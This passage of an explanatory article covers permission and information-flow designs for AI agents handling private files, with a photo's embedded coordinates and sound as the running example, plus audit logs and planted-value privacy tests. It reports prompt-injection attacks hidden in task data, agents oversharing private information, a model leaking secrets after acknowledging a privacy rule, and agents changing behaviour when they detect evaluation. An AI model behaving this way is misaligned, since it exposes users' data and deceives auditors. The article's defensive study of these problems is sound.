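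The gap is large, although Anthropic was studying its own product, and testers may have been less careful because the projects weren't theirs. The dangerous commands were also recognisable from the prompt. But a request to open a birthday photo looks harmless to a person, and probably to a classifier, unless something indicates that the file contains sound.

Anthropic has given the classifier rules about where sensitive information may go, and the classifier checks whether some code uploads are going to a public or private destination. This is closer to contextual integrity than a simple list of allowed actions would be. But the classifier can apply such a rule to a photo's coordinates only if it can detect that the agent is sending them.

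Users can still choose more supervision, and Anthropic suggests that they consider returning to manual approval for consequential work in its Chrome extension, such as payments and messages. In Slack, a workplace chat service, Claude asks before it first uses a person's connected accounts. If the person chooses "Allow", Claude continues in auto mode and checks with them before posting anything that looks sensitive.

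### What the user knows

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about involving users. They built a platform for comparing permission designs and tested six in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could significantly improve privacy and security, and that help from an AI model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every context, and they warn that designers must allow for people who tire of permission prompts.

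The two results are compatible. A classifier may be better at spotting a destructive command, but people have information that it lacks. In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a relative.

Simulated users are weak evidence of how real people behave, but they let researchers repeat the same test with every design. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. The same risk exists when Android's photo picker remembers an answer about location.

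Janus compares ways of making a decision, but the user's knowledge helps only if the request names the content concerned.

### Finding the smallest sufficient permission

Software can also limit an agent by giving it fewer permissions from the start. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits a plan listing the calls it needs to make to services such as Gmail, and a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that allows them. If the user hasn't already granted these permissions, MiniScope requests them. It then checks every call, and the agent never holds the user's real credentials.

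MiniScope uses the scopes that services already publish, such as Google Drive's `drive.file`. Each scope allows certain calls. If everything scope A allows is also allowed by scope B, MiniScope places A below B in a hierarchy. It also gives each scope a cost, which is the number of calls it allows, and solves this problem:

`minimise Σ cost(v) × x_v`

`subject to: for each call in the plan, at least one chosen scope allows it`

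Here *x_v* is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent needs to make two calls. Scope A allows the first and has a weight of 5, scope B allows the second and has a weight of 6, and scope C allows both and has a weight of 8. Picking the lowest-weight scope for each call separately would give A and B, with a total weight of 11, so the solver picks C instead. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 calls have more than one route through the hierarchy.

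Zhu and colleagues generated test requests for ten real applications. When language models, rather than MiniScope, chose the permissions, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18–60% of cases, depending on the type of user.

But counting calls is a crude measure of privacy. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on the user's own calendars. Both scopes allow the same calls, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent, although the user's own appointments are much more likely to be private.

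A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives apps access to Microsoft's services, there were at least two minimal sets of permissions, and neither was contained in the other. The figure for Google was 3.2%.

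In one of Xu's Google examples, an agent needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, a data service, and either of two scopes is sufficient. One allows 286 calls, including some that change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 calls across many more services. MiniScope's usual scoring would favour the scope with fewer calls, even though that scope lets the agent change data. Xu sensibly recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

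MiniScope can't treat parts of a file differently if one call returns them all. Downloading an original photo from Drive is a single operation, so the agent gets the picture and any sound together. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes more specific permissions, which cover the particular data in a task as well as the type of operation. These could limit an agent to one photo or one recipient, but the photo would still arrive whole unless the service offered its parts separately.

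AC4A comes closer, because each application defines its own tree of resources. A photo app could in principle list the picture, coordinates and sound as separate resources. The protection would depend on that app's code, which is why Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic. AC4A can also hide part of a web page from the agent while the user sees the whole page.

### Labels that follow the data

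Information-flow control labels data and enforces rules on where that data, and anything computed from it, may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that works this way. Its labels record who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. Developers set the rules, so FIDES isn't among the 21 systems with user-defined policies.

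Suppose the parent asks an agent to email the editor of the school newsletter a description of the birthday photo, with the date. The tool that opens the photo returns three fields and labels each with the people who may read it:

```
picture:      {parent, editor}
date:         {parent, editor}
coordinates:  {parent}
```

In the simplest version of the design, the model reads all three fields and writes a draft. Suppose the draft includes the coordinates as the place of the party. The software can't tell which fields influenced which words, so it labels the whole draft with only the people who may read everything the model saw:

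`{parent, editor} ∩ {parent, editor} ∩ {parent} = {parent}`

The agent can save this draft in the parent's own mailbox, where only the parent can read it. Before it sends the email, the software checks whether every recipient is on the label:

`{editor} ⊆ {parent}   →   false, so block the email`

This works only if the label stays with the saved draft. If the mail service discards the label, an agent that opens the draft the next day cannot check it. The parent could also press "Send" without noticing the coordinates.

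Another problem with the simple version is that it would block the email even if the draft didn't mention the coordinates, because the model had read them. FIDES avoids this by storing the coordinates separately and showing the model only a placeholder, such as `#read_photo_0.coordinates`. The model can then write a description that the editor may read. If it puts the placeholder in the email, FIDES fills in the value, finds the stricter label and blocks the email.

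Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking, with attacks hidden in some of the data. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks without these checks and none with them. But the checks also stopped legitimate work. With no attack, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged equally across four task areas, compared with 42% for the simple version with checks and 50% for FIDES. FIDES did better with o1, a more capable model, though both models are now old.

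The researchers put an "untrusted" label on every field that an attack used, so the tests show what the checks can do when the labels are right, but not whether developers could label real files correctly. In these tests, FIDES used placeholders only for untrusted data, not for confidential data such as the coordinates in the birthday photo.

FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the agent read the coordinates and then contacted a bakery in the same town, the choice of bakery would reveal roughly where the family lives, even if the message didn't.

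### One label for a whole file

FIDES allows separate labels for parts of a tool's result, but it also allows one label for everything. With a single label on the birthday photo, a developer would have to choose between blocking a useful email and letting the coordinates through:

| Labels on the photo | Email with the description only | Email that includes the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| One label: parent only | Blocked | Blocked |
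| One label: parent and editor | Sent | Sent |
| Separate labels, model reads every field | Blocked | Blocked |
| Separate labels, placeholder for the coordinates | Sent | Blocked |

Only the last arrangement gives the right result in both cases. It requires a tool that can parse the format into separate fields, and a placeholder for any field the recipient may not read. If a tool returns Osei's job offer as one block of text containing both the old and new salaries, FIDES can only label the block as a whole.

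Automatic labels can also be wrong. Labels based on Excel's hidden-sheet markings would have missed the Northern Ireland police's personnel list.

Removing data the task doesn't need is simpler than labeling it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends applying least privilege to what a tool returns, for example by redacting sensitive fields before the model reads them. Labels are more useful when the agent needs the data but mustn't pass it on.

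### Summaries and short answers

A model's summary is hard to label because it can reveal information without repeating it. Suppose the model reads Osei's job offer, including the deleted figure of £48,000, and writes to the applicant that "there may be some room to negotiate". A search of the message for that figure would find nothing, but the applicant would still learn that the salary may be negotiable.

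FIDES cautiously gives a summary the combined restrictions of everything the model read. That would stop this message, but it would also stop a summary that mentioned only the current salary of £41,000, which the applicant is supposed to see. Costa and colleagues describe other research on identifying which inputs affected an answer, then generating the answer again from those inputs alone. This can justify a less restrictive label, but it depends on identifying the right inputs.

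Another option is to limit the form of the answer. A separate model with no tools reads the hidden data and returns only "yes", "no" or a choice from a fixed list. FIDES can record this limit in the label, and a developer can allow these answers in places where free text is blocked. An agent could then learn whether a photo was taken at home without learning the address.

Short answers can still add up. A town measuring 10 by 10 kilometres contains a million squares 10 metres wide, so 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could be enough to find a house:

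`log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20`

FIDES's rule for combining labels doesn't count how many such answers an agent has received. Even a single answer can be sensitive, such as whether the aunt mentioned a hospital.

Labels also don't separate what a picture shows from what a model can infer from it. In the newsletter example, the editor is allowed to see the picture, so anything the model infers from it gets the same label. If the model recognises the street through the window and names it in the email, FIDES will allow the email, even though it would have blocked one containing the house's coordinates.

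## Defining and auditing a grant by content and purpose

Labels can enforce a limit only after someone has set it. A user with a folder of 200 holiday photos might tell an agent, "Choose the best 20 and email them to my sister." The request specifies the files, the task and the recipient, but not the kinds of content. If every picture is a Live Photo, the folder also contains ten minutes of sound and 200 sets of coordinates.

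The table below fills in what the request leaves open. The task and the table are illustrations and don't come from an existing product.

| Content | May the agent read it? | Purpose | Who else may receive it | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Yes, all 200 | Choose the best 20 | The sister, chosen 20 only | After the agent sends the email |
| Time | Yes | Skip near-identical shots and cover the whole trip | Nobody | After the agent chooses |
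| Coordinates | No | None | Nobody | No access |
| Sound | No | None | Nobody | No access |
| Edit history | No | None | Nobody | No access |
| Inferences about people | Only who appears repeatedly and whether their eyes are open | Include everyone | Nobody | After the agent sends the email |
| Inferences about places | Only broad types, such as "beach" | Vary the selection | Nobody | After the agent sends the email |

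"Who else" means anyone besides the company that runs the agent, because that company receives whatever a cloud-based model reads. The rows on inferences limit what the agent saves or reports, not what the model recognises. When access ends, the agent should also delete its working copies and notes, or it could keep using them.

The limit on recipients matters even for content the agent never reads. An agent could look only at the pictures, then attach the original files, which would also send the sister the coordinates and sound it hadn't opened. She may not mind, but she could forward the files to people the user has never met.

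### Three designs for the holiday task

The simplest design gives the agent the whole folder. The agent can choose the photos, and if the user asks it to group them by place, it can use the coordinates immediately. But it could also transcribe the sound, and embedded content stays out of the email only if the agent is careful to exclude it. Access may also continue after the task ends, as it did in the Claude Cowork sessions that Michael and Roesner tested.

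In a stricter design, the agent gets only stripped copies. Before it starts, ordinary software creates 200 new image files that contain only the picture and the time. Building new files from the pixels is safer than deleting known fields from the old ones, because it also leaves out fields the programmer didn't know about. The agent can't read or forward anything left out of the copies, and the user can inspect them beforehand.

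This design fails when the user asks the agent to group photos by place. Without coordinates, the agent has to guess from the pictures, and even recent models can't locate most photos to within a kilometre. To improve its guesses, the agent might run an image search, which would send the family's pictures to another company. Withholding the coordinates could therefore make the result less accurate and less private.

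The remaining design gives the agent full access but restricts what it may do with the content. Microsoft Research's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a tool that could help enforce such restrictions. It breaks a planned disclosure into the five parameters of contextual integrity, then decides whether to allow or withhold each flow. With such a checker, the agent could use coordinates to group the photos and still keep the coordinates out of the email. But the checker might miss a heading such as "Day 4, near the clinic", which contains no coordinates. The provider may also have received ten minutes of sound for a task that didn't need any.

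| Situation | Whole folder | Stripped copies | Full access with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for the best 20 photos | Works | Works | Works |
| User asks for groups by place | Works | Agent has to guess | Works |
| Agent attaches the files it received | Sister gets sound and coordinates | Sister gets picture and time | Depends on the check |
| Provider can receive sound and coordinates | Yes | No | Yes |
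| Agent recognises the hotel and names it | Possible | Possible | Depends on the check |

For this task, a combination works better than any one of them. The agent starts with stripped copies. If the user asks for groups by place, a small program on the user's computer reads the coordinates and gives the agent only a group number for each photo. Rounding the coordinates to one decimal place would be a crude way to form the groups:

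`41.158, −8.629   →   41.2, −8.6`

`41.148, −8.611   →   41.1, −8.6`

These two points in Porto are less than 2 kilometres apart but are in different groups. A better program would group photos taken within a set distance of each other. The model might still recognise Porto, but it wouldn't get the hotel's exact position from the coordinates.

Only the coordinates row of the grant has to change. The grouping program may now read the coordinates, but only until it has made the groups. The user's request is good evidence of permission for this, so a separate prompt would add little. But the request doesn't settle whether the sister should see place names as headings, so the agent should ask before including them.

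### Permissions tied to a purpose or context

Tying permissions to purposes is older than AI agents. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2008 database design by Byun and Li that stores the permitted purposes with the data and compares them with the purpose of each access request. Checking purposes is harder with an agent, whose purpose can change within a minute from choosing photos to grouping them. An agent that states its own purpose can describe any access as "choosing photos", so the purpose should come from the user's request.

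In *Contextual Agent Security*, Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian (2025) proposed generating a new policy for each purpose, in a form that a person can verify. Their example, in the abstract on Tsai's Google Research staff profile, is deleting email. Whether a deletion is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the goal is to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work or personal use.

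Google Cloud's platform for business agents now uses the design to check planned actions against the user's intent and plain-language rules before they run, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. For the holiday task, such a check could confirm that the email has 20 attachments and goes to the sister, but it would have to open the attachments to find out whether they contain sound.

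Tsai and Bagdasarian also co-wrote, with many others, Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a 116-page report from October 2026 that grew out of a workshop in New York the previous year. It extends contextual integrity from privacy to security, so that both depend on whether an action is appropriate in its context. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (2026), the report recommends several layers of defence, including a "contextual policy engine" that checks actions before they run.

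PyTorchKR also describes the conflict behind the report, which is that agents need more data and permissions to be more useful, while least privilege and data minimisation require giving them less. The holiday task is a small example, because the agent doesn't need the coordinates until the user asks for groups by place. The report's main result is a list of 51 open problems. It gives no performance figures, so it is better evidence of what researchers consider unsolved than of how well a policy engine works.

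*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that policies written by a language model are not guaranteed to satisfy least privilege or contextual integrity. Tsai and Bagdasarian's design partly addresses this problem by letting a person check the policy, but that person may approve it without reading it.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) gives each sensitive fact *f* a set of permitted recipients, *A(f)*. For the holiday task, this could be:

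`A(chosen pictures) = {sister}`

`A(coordinates) = {}`

Before acting, the agent simulates what the recipient could learn, because they can combine an innocent message with what they already know. For instance, the sister might recognise a café near her flat and realise that the user was in town without visiting her. To predict this, the agent would have to know where she lives, so the check may require more personal data.

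### Permissions that expire

An agent can also get access in stages. *Enabling Privacy-compliant and Context-aware Tool Use by Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Carbune, Wichers and Riva, 2025) proposes expanding access as the user demonstrates trust, instead of granting broad permissions in advance. This suits the holiday task, where the agent needs the pictures first and the coordinates only later. But if the system treats repeated approvals as trust, it may expand access when the user is just tired of prompts.

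Withdrawing access is harder. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent shares a user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a reservation and tries another, but the first restaurant still has the address. If several agents are working on the task, some may continue because they don't know that the user has withdrawn permission. Few research systems let users revoke permissions, and Michael and Roesner found two that allow it only between sessions.

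The holiday grant can end when the agent sends the email, but it also needs a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, in case the agent never finishes. The deadline should cover the agent's memory too. Otherwise, a note about who appeared in the holiday photos could influence an unrelated task next year. Jenkins and colleagues warn that as an agent accumulates information, the connection to the original purpose weakens.

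### What an audit log should record

An audit log should let someone compare what an agent did with what the user allowed. The software that controls access to the files should write it, because an agent's own account may be wrong. An invented log for one holiday photo might look like this:

```
14:02  READ  photo 087: picture, time     tool: image viewer   grant: choose photos
14:03  SAVE  photo 087: "beach"           tool: agent's notes  grant: choose photos
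14:20  READ  photo 087: coordinates       tool: place grouper  grant: group by place
14:20  GIVE  photo 087: group 3           to: agent            grant: group by place
14:31  SEND  photo 087: picture           to: sister           grant: email 20 photos
```

Each entry names the part of the photo the agent accessed, since "opened photo 087" wouldn't show whether it had listened to the sound. The entry also names the tool, because an image viewer and a Python script can reach different parts of the same file. The grant identifies the request that justified the access, so a reviewer can check that the user asked to group the photos by place before the program read the coordinates.

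For the `SEND` entry, the software must inspect the attachment itself, because the agent can attach an original file without listening to its sound. A list of what the agent read would then omit that sound. The log should also include refused attempts, such as a request to open the sound track.

Derived facts are the weakest part of any such log, because software can record "beach" when the agent writes it in its notes but can't record a conclusion that stays inside the model. Jenkins and colleagues point out that some steps may also happen on another company's systems, so the person supervising an agent may see only the result.

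### Keeping the log from becoming another private archive

A log detailed enough to hold an agent to account can become a form of surveillance, a problem that Jenkins and colleagues call the traceability paradox. If the holiday log copied every coordinate and transcribed every remark, it would be easier to search than the photos.

The simplest remedy is to record the kind of content but not its value, as the example does with coordinates. The note "beach" is harmless, but an agent might also write "man with hospital wristband". The shared log could list the second note as "description of a person" and keep its wording on the user's device.

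Replacing a value with a hash, a fixed-length code computed from it, offers little protection when there are few possible values. Coordinates with four decimal places identify a spot about 11 metres across, and a town might have only about a million such spots. Someone who knew the town could hash the coordinates of every spot and find the match within seconds. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

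Jenkins and colleagues also suggest layered logs, different access for different roles, cryptographic checks against tampering, and separate retention periods for routine data and evidence. They propose judging these measures by whether people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. For example, the user might see the whole holiday log, while the provider's support staff could see only that a program read coordinates and did not send them to anyone.

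Google limits one kind of record in a similar way. Human reviewers may read queries to Ask Photos, its assistant for searching a photo library, but Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* explains that these queries don't include the photos or the assistant's answers. Google also removes sensitive content, and users can turn the review off. But if a user sends feedback, Google attaches the conversation, including the answers. A query alone can also be revealing, for example "photos of my scar after the operation".

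Deleting a log as soon as the task ends would protect privacy, but the log would then be unavailable in a dispute like Aten's, which arose days after Muse's launch. For household use, a reasonable compromise might be to keep detailed entries for a month, and after that only a list of what the agent sent and to whom.

### Testing an agent with planted values

A log is useful only if it is accurate. An outside tester can check it by planting false values in a file and looking for them afterwards, much as Reardon and colleagues searched phone apps' traffic for known values. Sam Patterson's test of o3 with false GPS tags was an informal version. A more systematic test could work as follows:

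1. Take an indoor Live Photo that gives no clue to its location. Add coordinates in rural Mongolia and record a distinctive phrase, such as "the copper heron left on Thursday", in its sound.
2. Make a control copy without the coordinates or the phrase.
3. Give the agent each version and ask it to do something unrelated, such as write a caption or brighten the picture.
4. Search its outputs and network traffic for the planted values, including the names of nearby places, other coordinate formats and translations of the phrase.
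5. Ask the agent to group photos by place and to transcribe the sound. If the planted values don't appear even then, the search may be missing them.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies five places where an agent can expose data: its input, its tools, its memory, its outputs and its messages to other agents. A tester should search all five for the phrase. The phrase won't appear as text in a compressed sound track, so the tester also has to look for the track itself and transcribe any audio that leaves the device.

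If the agent uploads the original photo, both planted values reach the provider even if the model never reads them. The upload violates a grant meant to keep the values from the provider, but it doesn't prove that the agent used them.

One run isn't enough, because an agent may behave differently each time. If it leaked a planted value in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one leak would be:

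`in 20 runs: 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%`

`in 59 runs: 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%`

Even then, the search could miss an agent that used the coordinates without repeating them. Changing only the coordinates can help detect this. If an agent consistently chooses different photos when the coordinates change from Mongolia to Paris, it is probably using location.

A test on the user's device can't detect traffic between the provider's servers and an outside search engine, or show what data the provider keeps. It also can't catch facts the agent infers from the picture, because the tester didn't plant them. A recipient may also deduce a fact that no message contains, as in the example of the sister and the café.

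An agent may also recognise the test. Jenkins and colleagues warn that agents may change their behaviour when they know someone is evaluating them, and a photo with a remark about a copper heron is fairly noticeable. A more ordinary phrase would attract less suspicion but would be more likely to turn up by coincidence.

### Published audits of AI agents

None of the works cited here plants coordinates or sound in a file and then searches an AI assistant's traffic for them. The closest audits test whether agents disclose information available to them in apps, conversations or websites.

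*Capable but Careless* (2026) introduced AgentCIBench, which tests agents that operate several applications on a screen. No attacker is involved, and an agent fails by including more information than the task calls for. Of 15 leading agents, 11 leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leakage rate was 67.9%, according to the blog post *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default*. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, since many ordinary tasks offer less opportunity to overshare. But the result suggests a real risk of oversharing in the holiday task if the agent has full access and has to decide what belongs in the email.

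Earlier results suggest that audits should include long sessions. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) reported that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models had access to a persistent store of data. In conversations with several parties, GPT-4 leaked confidential information 22% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-3.5. These models are now old, but half of GPT-4's leaks occurred even though it had explicitly acknowledged the privacy requirement. An agent's promise to ignore the sound in a photo would therefore be weak evidence that it had done so.

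Microsoft Research found substantially higher privacy risks when it turned fixed test questions into changing environments in which agents had to act. Auditors who only ask a model whether it would share a photo's coordinates could therefore underestimate the risk.

Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has drafted a list of risks and a six-stage scheme for grading incidents. It aims to release benchmarks based on the draft in 2027, and these may improve on existing ones. Adding files with planted coordinates and sound to the new benchmarks would take fairly little work.

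### Defaults for common tasks

An obvious objection is that nobody wants to fill in a table with seven rows before emailing some photos. Users would soon approve it without reading it, as they do with other prompts. But software could fill in the table from a default for each common task. These examples are again illustrative:

| Task | What the agent gets by default | When it asks |
|---|---|---|
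| Write a caption | A smaller copy of the picture | Before naming a person or place |
| Sort by date | Time | Not needed |
| Choose photos and email them | Picture and time | Before adding a recipient |
| Group by place | Picture and group numbers | Before sending place names to anyone |
| Find the photo with singing | Picture and sound | Before saving a transcript |
| Back up the folder | Permission to copy files without opening them | Before using a new destination |

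For the holiday task, the user would see one line: "Looks at 200 photos and emails 20 to your sister, without location or sound." They could have the photos grouped by place just by asking.

Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which an agent asks only when it departs from its expected path, though they consider the right threshold an open question. Salerno and colleagues summarise a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to approving everything at the end. This supports having an agent ask during the task, when it needs a new kind of content.

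Yan's experiment suggests that users shouldn't be left to write these rules themselves. Specialists could instead write the defaults and test them with planted values, though Yan's study didn't examine this. The specialists' employer may also influence which defaults they choose. An agent's provider may prefer broad defaults because more data can improve its product, and Apple and Google chose opposite defaults for location in their photo pickers.

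The software could also choose the wrong default. "Send my sister the ones from the lake" looks like an ordinary request to choose and email photos, but location data would help the agent find them. A language model would probably have to interpret such requests, so the objection to policies written by models still partly applies. But choosing from a short list of tested grants is safer than writing a new one each time, because even a wrong choice has known limits. If no grant on the list fits a request, the agent can start with the picture alone and ask when it needs more.
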